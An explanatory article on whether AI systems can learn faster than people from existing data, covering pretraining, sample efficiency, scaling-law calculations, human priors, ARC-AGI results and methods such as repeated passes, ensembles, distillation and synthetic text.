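# Whether AI can learn faster than people from existing data, without new interaction with the world

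## What it means to learn from existing data

Most modern AI systems begin by learning from existing data, meaning records that people or machines made before training started. These records may include books, web pages, scientific measurements, video, or logs of what customers bought. The system can read the data but cannot add to it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the model predicts the data well.

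People learn from records too, but they learn much by acting and waiting to see what happens. A farmer who tries a new variety of wheat has to wait for the harvest, and a doctor who changes a prescription may wait months to see whether the patient improves. If an AI could learn the same things from existing harvest figures and medical files, it could skip the wait. How far that is possible depends partly on what the records contain and partly on what "learning faster" means.

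### Training by prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this step in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four candidates. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

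The correct answer is already in the record, where the next word is "all". The training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, here −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.5.

An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In this example, the loss pushes the model's score for "all" up in proportion to the missing probability of 0.56, and pushes the scores for "the", "your" and "that" down in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The next time similar words come up, the model gives "all" a slightly higher probability.

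The program then adds the actual next word, "all", to the context, whichever word the model had favoured, and computes the next prediction. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. The model's predictions therefore have no effect on its next input. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because each one is the next word in the text.

Feedback comes very fast during training. The American company Arcee AI released a language model named Trinity Large in early 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, and Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that training on it took 33 days. That is about 6 million scored predictions a second. The program averaged the loss over a batch of predictions before each adjustment of the weights. The batches grew to 134 million tokens, and at that size it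 adjusted the weights about every 22 seconds.

When a drug trial runs for five years, the doctors wait five years for the result. In a journal article about the trial, the result appears a few thousand tokens after the description of the trial, and a model's prediction of it is scored as quickly as any other prediction. The model can therefore learn from the result without waiting five years. The article is an imperfect substitute for the wait, though, because only a handful of its tokens carry the result, and the training loss gives each of them no more weight than any other token.

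This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. To check progress, developers set aside some text that the model never trains on and measure the model's average loss on it, called the validation loss. Lower is better. A model that had merely memorised its training text would do well on that text but badly on the held-out text.

An epoch is one complete pass over the training text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained small models on 10 billion tokens by running four epochs over a collection of 2.5 billion. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a collection of 20 trillion, which is less than one epoch.

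Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reports pretraining its model Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 20 trillion tokens and then training it in several more stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and the use of software tools. In reinforcement learning, the system tries outputs or actions and receives a score for them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike in pretraining, what the system does affects what it learns from.

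A model can also pick up a task after training, from instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. This is called in-context learning, and it changes none of the model's weights. It can look very fast, since two or three examples may be enough. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that some of this involves less learning than it appears to, because the examples seem mostly to convey what the task is and what form the answer should take, and even examples with wrong answers can help.

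### Three senses of "faster"

Learning faster than a person can mean needing fewer examples to acquire a skill, taking less calendar time, or ending up having learned more. These are easy to confuse, but a machine can do one without the others.

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), offers it as one definition of intelligence. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, call it data efficiency and write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. In one of their models, a more efficient method performs like f(a·d), with a greater than 1, so it does as well with d examples as the old method would with a times as many. They also assume that returns eventually diminish, because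 the millionth example of a thing is less informative than the first.

That function does not include chips or hours, but calendar time depends heavily on both. Atkins said that Arcee could have used the previous generation of chips, and would probably have taken two to three months. This would have changed the date the model was ready but not its sample efficiency, because it would have needed the same 17 trillion tokens. The experiments in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* show even more clearly that training time can change while the amount of data stays the same. Models with 259 million weights, all trained on the same quantity of text, took 28 hours of processor time when they read in stretches of 512 tokens and 83 hours when they read in stretches of about 32,000.

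Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training runs for the leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also calculates that runs much longer than nine months make little economic sense, because a run that starts later, with better chips and methods, would overtake them.

A calculation based on reading speed shows how much the three senses differ. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English at about 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At a round 250 words a minute, someone who read for eight hours every day for 70 years would read 120,000 words a day and about 3.1 billion words in total, or roughly 4.1 billion tokens.

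| | Devoted reader | Trinity Large, pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 70 years | 33 days |
| Text read | 4.1 billion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Text read per day | 160,000 tokens | 515 billion tokens |

The training run processed the reader's lifetime of text every eleven or twelve minutes, and about 4,000 such lifetimes in total. For a more ordinary reader, who reads for an hour a day, the figure would be over 30,000. Trinity Large is not an extreme case. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens.

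The machine therefore learns far faster in calendar time, but it needs more examples per skill. The devoted reader would have been fluent, and probably expert in several subjects, after a small part of those 4.1 billion tokens. Children need even less. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do.

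How much the model learned in total is harder to say, since the 17 trillion tokens measure only what went into training. Text on the web is repetitive. DatologyAI, the company that prepared Arcee's data, also generated more than 8 trillion tokens by machine, mostly by rephrasing existing web documents, and a rephrased page probably adds less than a new one. Still, the text covered programming, science and 14 languages besides English, a wider range than any one person could read. For commercial purposes, that breadth may matter more than efficient learning. Patel, who thinks AI systems learn far less efficiently than people, argues that the inefficiency can be worthwhile because what a model learns once is then available in billions of sessions.

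### Interaction and intervention

Learning is interactive when the system's own actions determine which data it sees next. A child who drops a spoon to see what happens learns this way, and so does a program that plays chess against itself. Reinforcement learning is usually interactive, but the interaction need not involve the physical world. It is often with software, such as a program that checks mathematical answers. Pretraining is not interactive because it uses teacher forcing, which means that the next token the model sees is the same whatever it predicts.

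Intervention means setting a variable on purpose to see what follows, instead of watching it change by itself. For example, researchers intervene when they run a drug trial, but not when they read hospital records.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half with a severe form of a disease and half with a mild form. Of the severe cases, 30% die, and of the mild cases, 5%. A drug for the disease actually does nothing, but doctors gave it mainly to the sicker patients, 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The records will then show 25 deaths among the 100 treated patients and 10 among the 100 untreated.

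A model that learned from these records would correctly predict that patients on the drug die more often, but it would be wrong to conclude that the drug kills people. In a trial, researchers would assign the drug by coin toss, so about half of each group would get it, and the death rate would be about 17.5% with or without the drug. A model can therefore be excellent at predicting what tends to accompany a treatment while its user is badly mistaken about what the treatment causes. If the records include how ill each patient was, an analyst can compare equally ill patients and find that the drug does nothing. Without that information, adding more records of the same kind will only reproduce the misleading figure.

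Interaction and intervention often occur together, as when a scientist runs an experiment, but either can occur alone. For example, a system that picks which X-rays a radiologist should label next affects its own data without changing anything about any patient. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this active learning.

A system can also learn from interventions in which it had no part. Medical journals report many randomised trials, and internet companies keep logs of tests in which they showed two versions of a page to different visitors. A model that reads such records gets the results of experiments in which other people have already done the random assignment. An archive can therefore contain experimental results as well as observations. But the model cannot choose the next experiment, and has only the ones that people thought worth running and recorded.

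### The question in two parts

Whether AI can learn faster than people from existing data involves two questions. The first is how much a learner can extract from a fixed archive with better methods, more passes over the same text or more computing power. The second is what information the archive lacks, since no amount of computing can recover it.

Data has good coverage if it includes the situations, actions and skills that the learner will have to deal with. The hospital in the example has plenty of data on severely ill patients who got the drug but little on those who did not. Some gaps are harder to fill than others. Tucker and colleagues distinguish data that does not exist from data that is expensive to collect. Some ancient languages survive only in a limited number of fragments, and money can't produce more. Data from robots, chemical tests and medical tests could be collected, but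 somebody has to pay for the equipment and the time.

Companies fill some gaps in existing data by commissioning new examples. According to Patel, AI developers pay at least hundreds of human experts per skill to write worked examples of tasks such as preparing a securities filing. Once the examples are written, they are existing data, and a model can train on them without interacting with the world. But the model saves calendar time partly because the experts have already spent time doing the work.

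People disagree about the two questions partly because they have different fields in mind. Those who expect AI to learn a lot from existing data tend to think of language, code and mathematics, where the records are vast and often include the answers. Doubters tend to think of robotics or laboratory biology, where much less has been recorded. They also disagree about whether AI systems will find ways around gaps in the data themselves, and therefore about how much a need for new data would slow AI progress.

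## How much data people and AI systems need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over roughly 100,000 waking hours, that comes to about 200 million words by adulthood, which Patel treats as 200 million tokens. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes in 50,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion takes in 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but a full millionfold difference would require 200 trillion tokens. Based on published figures, Trinity Large trained on 85,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, and DeepSeek's larger model trained on 165,000 times as much.

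The human figure is also uncertain. Frank estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up with little talk around them has encountered about 30 million words, and a keen reader of the same age about 400 million. That is 40 million to 530 million tokens, so Trinity Large could have trained on 32,000 to 425,000 times as many tokens as a person. Even a child at the low end of Frank's range can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

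The person and the model don't end up equally capable, so these ratios don't measure sample efficiency. Some of the extra data gives the model greater breadth than a person has. Breadth probably doesn't account for all of the extra data, since Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters produced incoherent continuations at best.

### Evolution and the senses

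Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps pretraining only gives a model what evolution already gave the brain. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of so much training. It has about three billion letters, which Patel counts as 3 gigabytes, although 0.75 gigabytes is closer because each of the four possible letters needs only two bits. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel therefore thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

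The size of the genome limits how much knowledge it can carry, but not how much data that knowledge saves. For example, many networks that process images check for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. This takes a few lines of code and spares the network from learning to recognise an edge separately in every position. Samuel Knoche, who argues in a 2026 essay that most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair, sees innate drives similarly. Curiosity may take little space to encode, and it steers a learner towards situations it can learn from. But Knoche agrees with Patel that "evolution" explains little until somebody says what it supplied.

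Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Counting the senses, Patel estimates that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to a factor of hundreds or thousands. Knoche's estimate is far higher, at 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, because the optic nerves carry roughly 12 million bits a second. That is about 15 times as much as a model gets from 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, although much of what the eyes send is repetitive.

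Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both respond by pointing to blind and deafblind people. Byrnes notes that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

This is good evidence that people don't need sight to learn efficiently. It is weaker evidence that they don't need the senses in general, because 1% of Knoche's figure would still be as much information as 6 trillion tokens of text. A blind child also handles objects and asks questions. A model in pretraining doesn't take part in conversations, and Frank suggests that doing so may itself help children, since adults simplify what they say to a child and respond to what the child does.

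### Whether a much larger model would need less data

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps AI developers only need to build bigger models to match people's efficiency. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of a model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's rough figure for current frontier models.

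Patel tests this idea with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's loss to its size and its data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The size term A/N^a shrinks as the model grows, and the data term B/D^b shrinks as the data grows.

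The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The budget is best spent, or compute-optimal, when a small shift either way no longer lowers the loss, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The size term, A/N^a, is then b/a times the data term, B/D^b, so they add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

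Now suppose that the model is infinitely large. Its size term is zero, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, that lets the data term grow to fill the space:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

When a and b are equal, the data term can double. It changes so slowly with the amount of data that doubling it requires cutting the data to about a seventh.

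The exact number depends on the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla paper's runs from a published chart and found that the original constants did not fit them well. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another fit for a different collection of web text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) fits a revised formula to its own training runs and to a set called Farseer.

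| Fit | a | b | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's figure of about ten is therefore roughly right, if a little generous. Patel attributes the limit to the formula adding the two terms, which treats size and data as independent. Videau and colleagues found that the two interact, so increasing both together lowers the loss more than the Chinchilla formula allows. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a power. But two models with the same sum still have the same loss, so the power cancels out and the limit remains.

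Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected fit, an infinitely large version would still need about 190 billion tokens to match it, over 900 times what Patel allows a person. A model the size of the brain would save less data. With both exponents at 0.353, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about four.

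The saving is larger if the model was trained on more data than is compute-optimal for its size. Knoche notes that developers have reason to do this, because small models are cheaper to run. A model trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens per weight has a size term more than twice its data term. An infinitely large model could match it with about 28 times less data, which is still far short of a factor of 50,000.

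The formula is much less certain to hold for anything like a brain. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that such fits predict poorly outside the range of tokens per weight covered by the original runs. A person with 200 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has 0.000002 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed even for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computing power. So an enormous but otherwise ordinary model trained on very little text would probably do even worse than the formula suggests.

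These constants also apply to only one way of training, so the calculation can't rule out a better learning method with different constants. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains get their efficiency from being far too large for their data, and that artificial networks could do the same if developers trained them with very large adjustments on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. The Chinchilla runs didn't test this proposal. The calculation does show that more weights alone won't close the gap, and Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether."

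### How much of the gap is prior knowledge

An adult who learns a new video game in two minutes has already had decades to learn about ladders, keys and falling. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it in several versions with the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

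People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of the key, the door and the enemies, players took 4.3 minutes. They took 6.1 minutes with misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes, and 7.7 minutes when the real objects were hidden among decoy blocks. When the researchers removed all the visual cues about objects at once, players took 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. They moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level.

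The researchers also ran a reinforcement learning program on a simpler game. It took about 4 million actions whether or not the game used familiar pictures, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters. It learned more slowly only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the design of its network, which builds in the assumption that similar-looking things are similar. That assumption is prior knowledge that takes almost no space to write down.

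Prior knowledge therefore made people about 11 times faster in this game. But people finished the simpler game in about 3,000 actions, over 1,000 times fewer than the program, so even if they had needed 11 times as many, they would still have used roughly 100 times fewer than the program. This estimate is rough because the two games differed and the players with no visual cues still knew that things fall and that arrow keys move a character. The program also dates from 2018, and newer ones need much less play.

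Knoche takes results like these to show that sample efficiency depends largely on what the learner already knows. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours draws on nearly two decades of other experience, whereas a network often starts with random weights. Knoche thinks the rest of the gap comes mainly from the brain's size and from a few techniques that frontier language models don't yet use widely, such as planning inside a learned simulator of the world. Most of these techniques would save data by using more computing power.

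Byrnes replied that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did instead. He says he never meant to compare the teenager's 30 hours with a car company's billions of miles. He also objects to counting only a program's real experience when it also practises on replayed or imagined data. People going over old memories mostly take in nothing new, so such practice takes time from the same lifetime in which they gather experience.

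Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Such a system might be too big for a car's computer, which could explain why nobody has built one. Byrnes doubts this. He agrees that the brain could in principle be something like an enormous language model, but rejects the idea for neuroscientific reasons. He expects that there is an undiscovered method that could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card.

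Byrnes's argument is hard to dismiss because the difference remains even when the machine has the same prior experience as the teenager. However, the fact that no such system exists is only weak evidence about what existing methods could do at a size nobody has tried. The game experiment doesn't settle the matter either, since it shows that prior knowledge helps a lot but not how efficiently people acquired it.

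Some investors are betting that a better method exists. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes considers people 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and may replace the standard way of adjusting weights. It raised $180 million in its first round, at a valuation of $1.5 billion according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need one-hundredth as much data. By May 2026 it had raised $100 million and was discussing a round of $300 million to $500 million, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. Even if Core Automation reached its goal, a model like Trinity Large would still need 170 billion tokens, 850 times Patel's figure for a person.

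### Learning one more skill

Learning one more skill after pretraining is arguably a fairer test, because the model no longer starts from nothing. Patel thinks models do badly on this test too. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but a model still needs hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Evolution and childhood don't explain this difference, because pretraining should already have made up for both.

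Knoche points instead to what models do with a prompt. A frontier model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and it can use a new software library after reading the manual once. Patel's examples involve changing the weights, which takes a lot of data but lasts. Knoche's involve in-context learning, which takes very little data, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends unless it saves notes or somebody trains it again. A person who learns a notation usually still remembers some of it days later.

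The ARC-AGI tests allow a direct comparison, because people and models get the same few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a handful of coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) tested people on the second version to establish a human baseline. Models have since scored higher than the average person on it, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that this average is unclear. The technical paper gives 75%, which easier puzzles may have raised, and the test's website gives 60%.

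A model can do well on these puzzles without first training on internet text. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that trained only on ARC puzzles, for a few hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses allowed for each, but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its engineers supplied some useful knowledge by giving it the row and column of every square, and by recolouring and rotating the training puzzles so that it would ignore such differences.

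The third version, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to the video game experiment. It has 135 small games with no instructions, so players have to find out the rules and the goal by acting. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public each spent up to 90 minutes on the games, with one attempt at each and the same information that models receive. At least two people beat each game, but in the 25 games with published recordings, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts.

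When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the higher score depended on OpenAI's own software, which rival developers can't use. That objection is fair when ranking models against each other, but it matters less when comparing them with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score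 when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions.

A pretrained model can therefore now learn some unfamiliar tasks from fewer actions than a typical person. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The result also doesn't measure how much data the model needed beforehand. But it is evidence against the view that a model that learns inefficiently in pretraining must also learn every new task inefficiently.

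AI systems lag behind in physical skills. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine frontier models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot, with five practice runs for each of ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, they put only five dishes into the rack, largely because they could not get the robot to grasp things.

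Slow learning may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, one of OpenAI's Astra models stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. After the experimenters improved the control software, the model succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts without further training.

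## Getting more out of a fixed collection of text

Making a model larger would close only a small part of the gap, but developers can also use computing power to train on the same text repeatedly, train several models on it, or have a model write more text from it. They have a growing reason to do so, because the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the amount of web text grows by about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

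Researchers usually express the gain as a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times as much data a standard method would need to match the result. The standard method differs between papers, so a higher multiplier doesn't always mean a better method.

### Repeated passes

Each token changes the weights only slightly, so one pass leaves much of the text unlearned. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains by reading the text again. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for up to 16 epochs, and trained models of the same sizes once on various amounts of fresh text. Suppose a model trains on U different tokens, and repetition brings the total to D. If its loss then equals that of a model that read U′ fresh tokens once, the value of a repeated token, relative to a fresh one, is

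(U′ − U) / (D − U)

If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth, on average, 0.9 of a fresh one.

The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text, and later passes added less. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of weights. That is around five passes at 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio used for Chinchilla, and around ten at 300.

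After too many passes over the same text, a model starts to overfit, which means that it memorises the text and its validation loss rises. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass, repetition left the model worse off. Larger models overfit sooner. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. The order matters too, since repeating each portion of the text several times before moving on gave much worse results than going through the whole collection each time.

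### Oversized models and ensembles

Developers can delay overfitting with regularization, which covers techniques that discourage memorizing. In weight decay, a common one, the training program shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each adjustment. A weight stays large only if training keeps enlarging it, which happens when the weight helps capture a pattern that recurs in many documents rather than a quirk of one.

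Kim and colleagues tested how far this goes with 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even when the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each. They then tuned the weight decay too, and the best setting for the larger models was 3.2. At the highest learning rate they used for the largest model, this shrinks each weight by 0.32% per adjustment instead of 0.01%. With the tuned settings, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the largest model did as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much text.

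Hiding parts of the input also helps. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens blanked out, so that the models could not rely on recognising the exact passage. They estimate that adding this method to strong weight decay is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

Another approach, called an ensemble, is to train several models separately and average their predictions. If one model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are about 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct word 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same text from different random starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, perhaps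 because each comes to rely on different clues in the text.

Kim and colleagues found that three models with 300 million weights each, averaged together, had a lower loss than they predicted for a single infinitely large model. Their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion weights each, had a multiplier of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The standard method used as the baseline already repeated the text the best number of times, so the multiplier measures what regularization and averaging add to repetition.

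### Learning from an older model's predictions

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. Developers can avoid this by distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the predictions of an older model or ensemble (the teacher). Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new model on a mix of that text and the original text. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the student's size.

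The student improved even when its teacher was a single model of the same size and design. The student's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model trained only on the original text.

This works even though the teacher has learned only from the same text, because neither model has extracted everything the text contains, and the teacher's predictions present what it did extract in a form that is easier to learn from. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the text shows only that the next word was "all", and the loss treats "the" and "that" as equally wrong. A teacher that gives "the" a probability of 0.33 and "that" 0.08 has learned from thousands of other sentences that "the" is much more plausible here. If the student trains towards a mixture of 55% text and 45% teacher, its target becomes about 0.75 for "all", 0.15 for "the", 0.07 for "your" and 0.04 for "that",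 so it learns about all four words from one example.

The teacher's confidence also changes how much each example counts. If the teacher gives the actual next word a very low probability, the word may be a misprint or an accident, and the student adjusts less towards it than it would from the text alone. A third explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that the student starts from new random weights, learns some clues that the teacher missed, and combines them with the teacher's, much as an ensemble would.

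None of this adds information about the world. A student model may reproduce its teacher's errors, and models trained repeatedly on only other models' output can deteriorate. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original text in the mixture.

### Slowrun and q0

The AI lab Q Labs runs a public challenge named Slowrun, which allows 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. The lowest validation loss wins. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, combined most of the methods above into one procedure for this challenge, using a model with 1.8 billion weights:

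1. Start one or more copies of the model from different random weights, and train each in cycles of two epochs. Each cycle begins with large adjustments, which move the model to a different solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. Save a snapshot of the weights at the end of every cycle.
2. After the first eight cycles, train the model on the previous snapshot's predictions as well as on the text.
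3. When training ends, use a small piece of text that no snapshot trained on to work out how much weight each snapshot should get in the average. For cheaper use, keep only the snapshots with the most weight.

In the second step, the loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE + α × T² × KL(teacher, student)

CE is the ordinary loss on the actual next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. T, the temperature, flattens both sets of probabilities a little, so less likely tokens count for more. The factor T² keeps this flattening from weakening the teacher's influence. α sets the balance between the text and the teacher. The best values were α = 0.45 and T = 1.2.

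Slowrun calculates multipliers by comparing a method's loss with the losses of ordinary models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens with nanochat, an open-source training program. The table applies the same comparison to the losses that Mandal and colleagues report for simpler methods.

| Method, on the same 100 million tokens | Validation loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3.802 | 2.3 |
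| Four passes | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Most of q0's gain comes from repetition, regularization and plain averaging. Without its distillation step, the 256-pass version had a loss of 3.028, equivalent to a multiplier of 10.8. Even one pass gives a multiplier of 2.3, because q0's design and settings suit small amounts of text better than nanochat's. So q0's multiplier of 12.9 does not show that it is two and a half times as good as Kim and colleagues' best method, which they compared with a stronger baseline.

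The saving in data requires a great deal of computation. Over 960 passes, q0 made 96 billion token predictions in training, roughly 75 times the 1.3 billion or so needed by the ordinary model it matched. The result is a collection of up to 480 snapshots, although a few of them provide most of the benefit.

The gains carried over to three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physical tasks. The largest version of q0 answered 66.0% correctly on average, about the same as an ordinary model trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which gives a multiplier of 16. This figure is less precise than the one for loss, since scoring one percentage point lower or higher would change it to about 13 or 19.

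### Text that a model writes

A model can also add to the collection by writing new text. This is most useful for a small specialised collection, such as one company's manuals, where each fact may appear only once and in one wording. A model trained on the sentence "the valve precedes the filter" may fail to answer correctly when asked what comes after the valve.

Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes a method called EntiGraph for getting more out of a fixed collection of text. A language model lists the people, objects and ideas in a document, then writes many passages about how they relate to each other. Training on these passages presents the same facts to the model in different ways.

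Yang also describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which works on a general collection. Ordinary pretraining mostly treats documents as unrelated, even when they have something in common, like a repair manual and a forum question about the same machine. This method finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to generate the second from the first. The model then generates new documents from ones throughout the collection, and pretraining uses these along with the originals.

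A model can write a passage that states a fact found in no single document. If one document gives the year a bridge opened and another says it closed 40 years later, the model can write down the year it closed. But if no document gives the bridge's cost, the model can only make up a plausible figure, and training on that figure may make the model more confident of something false.

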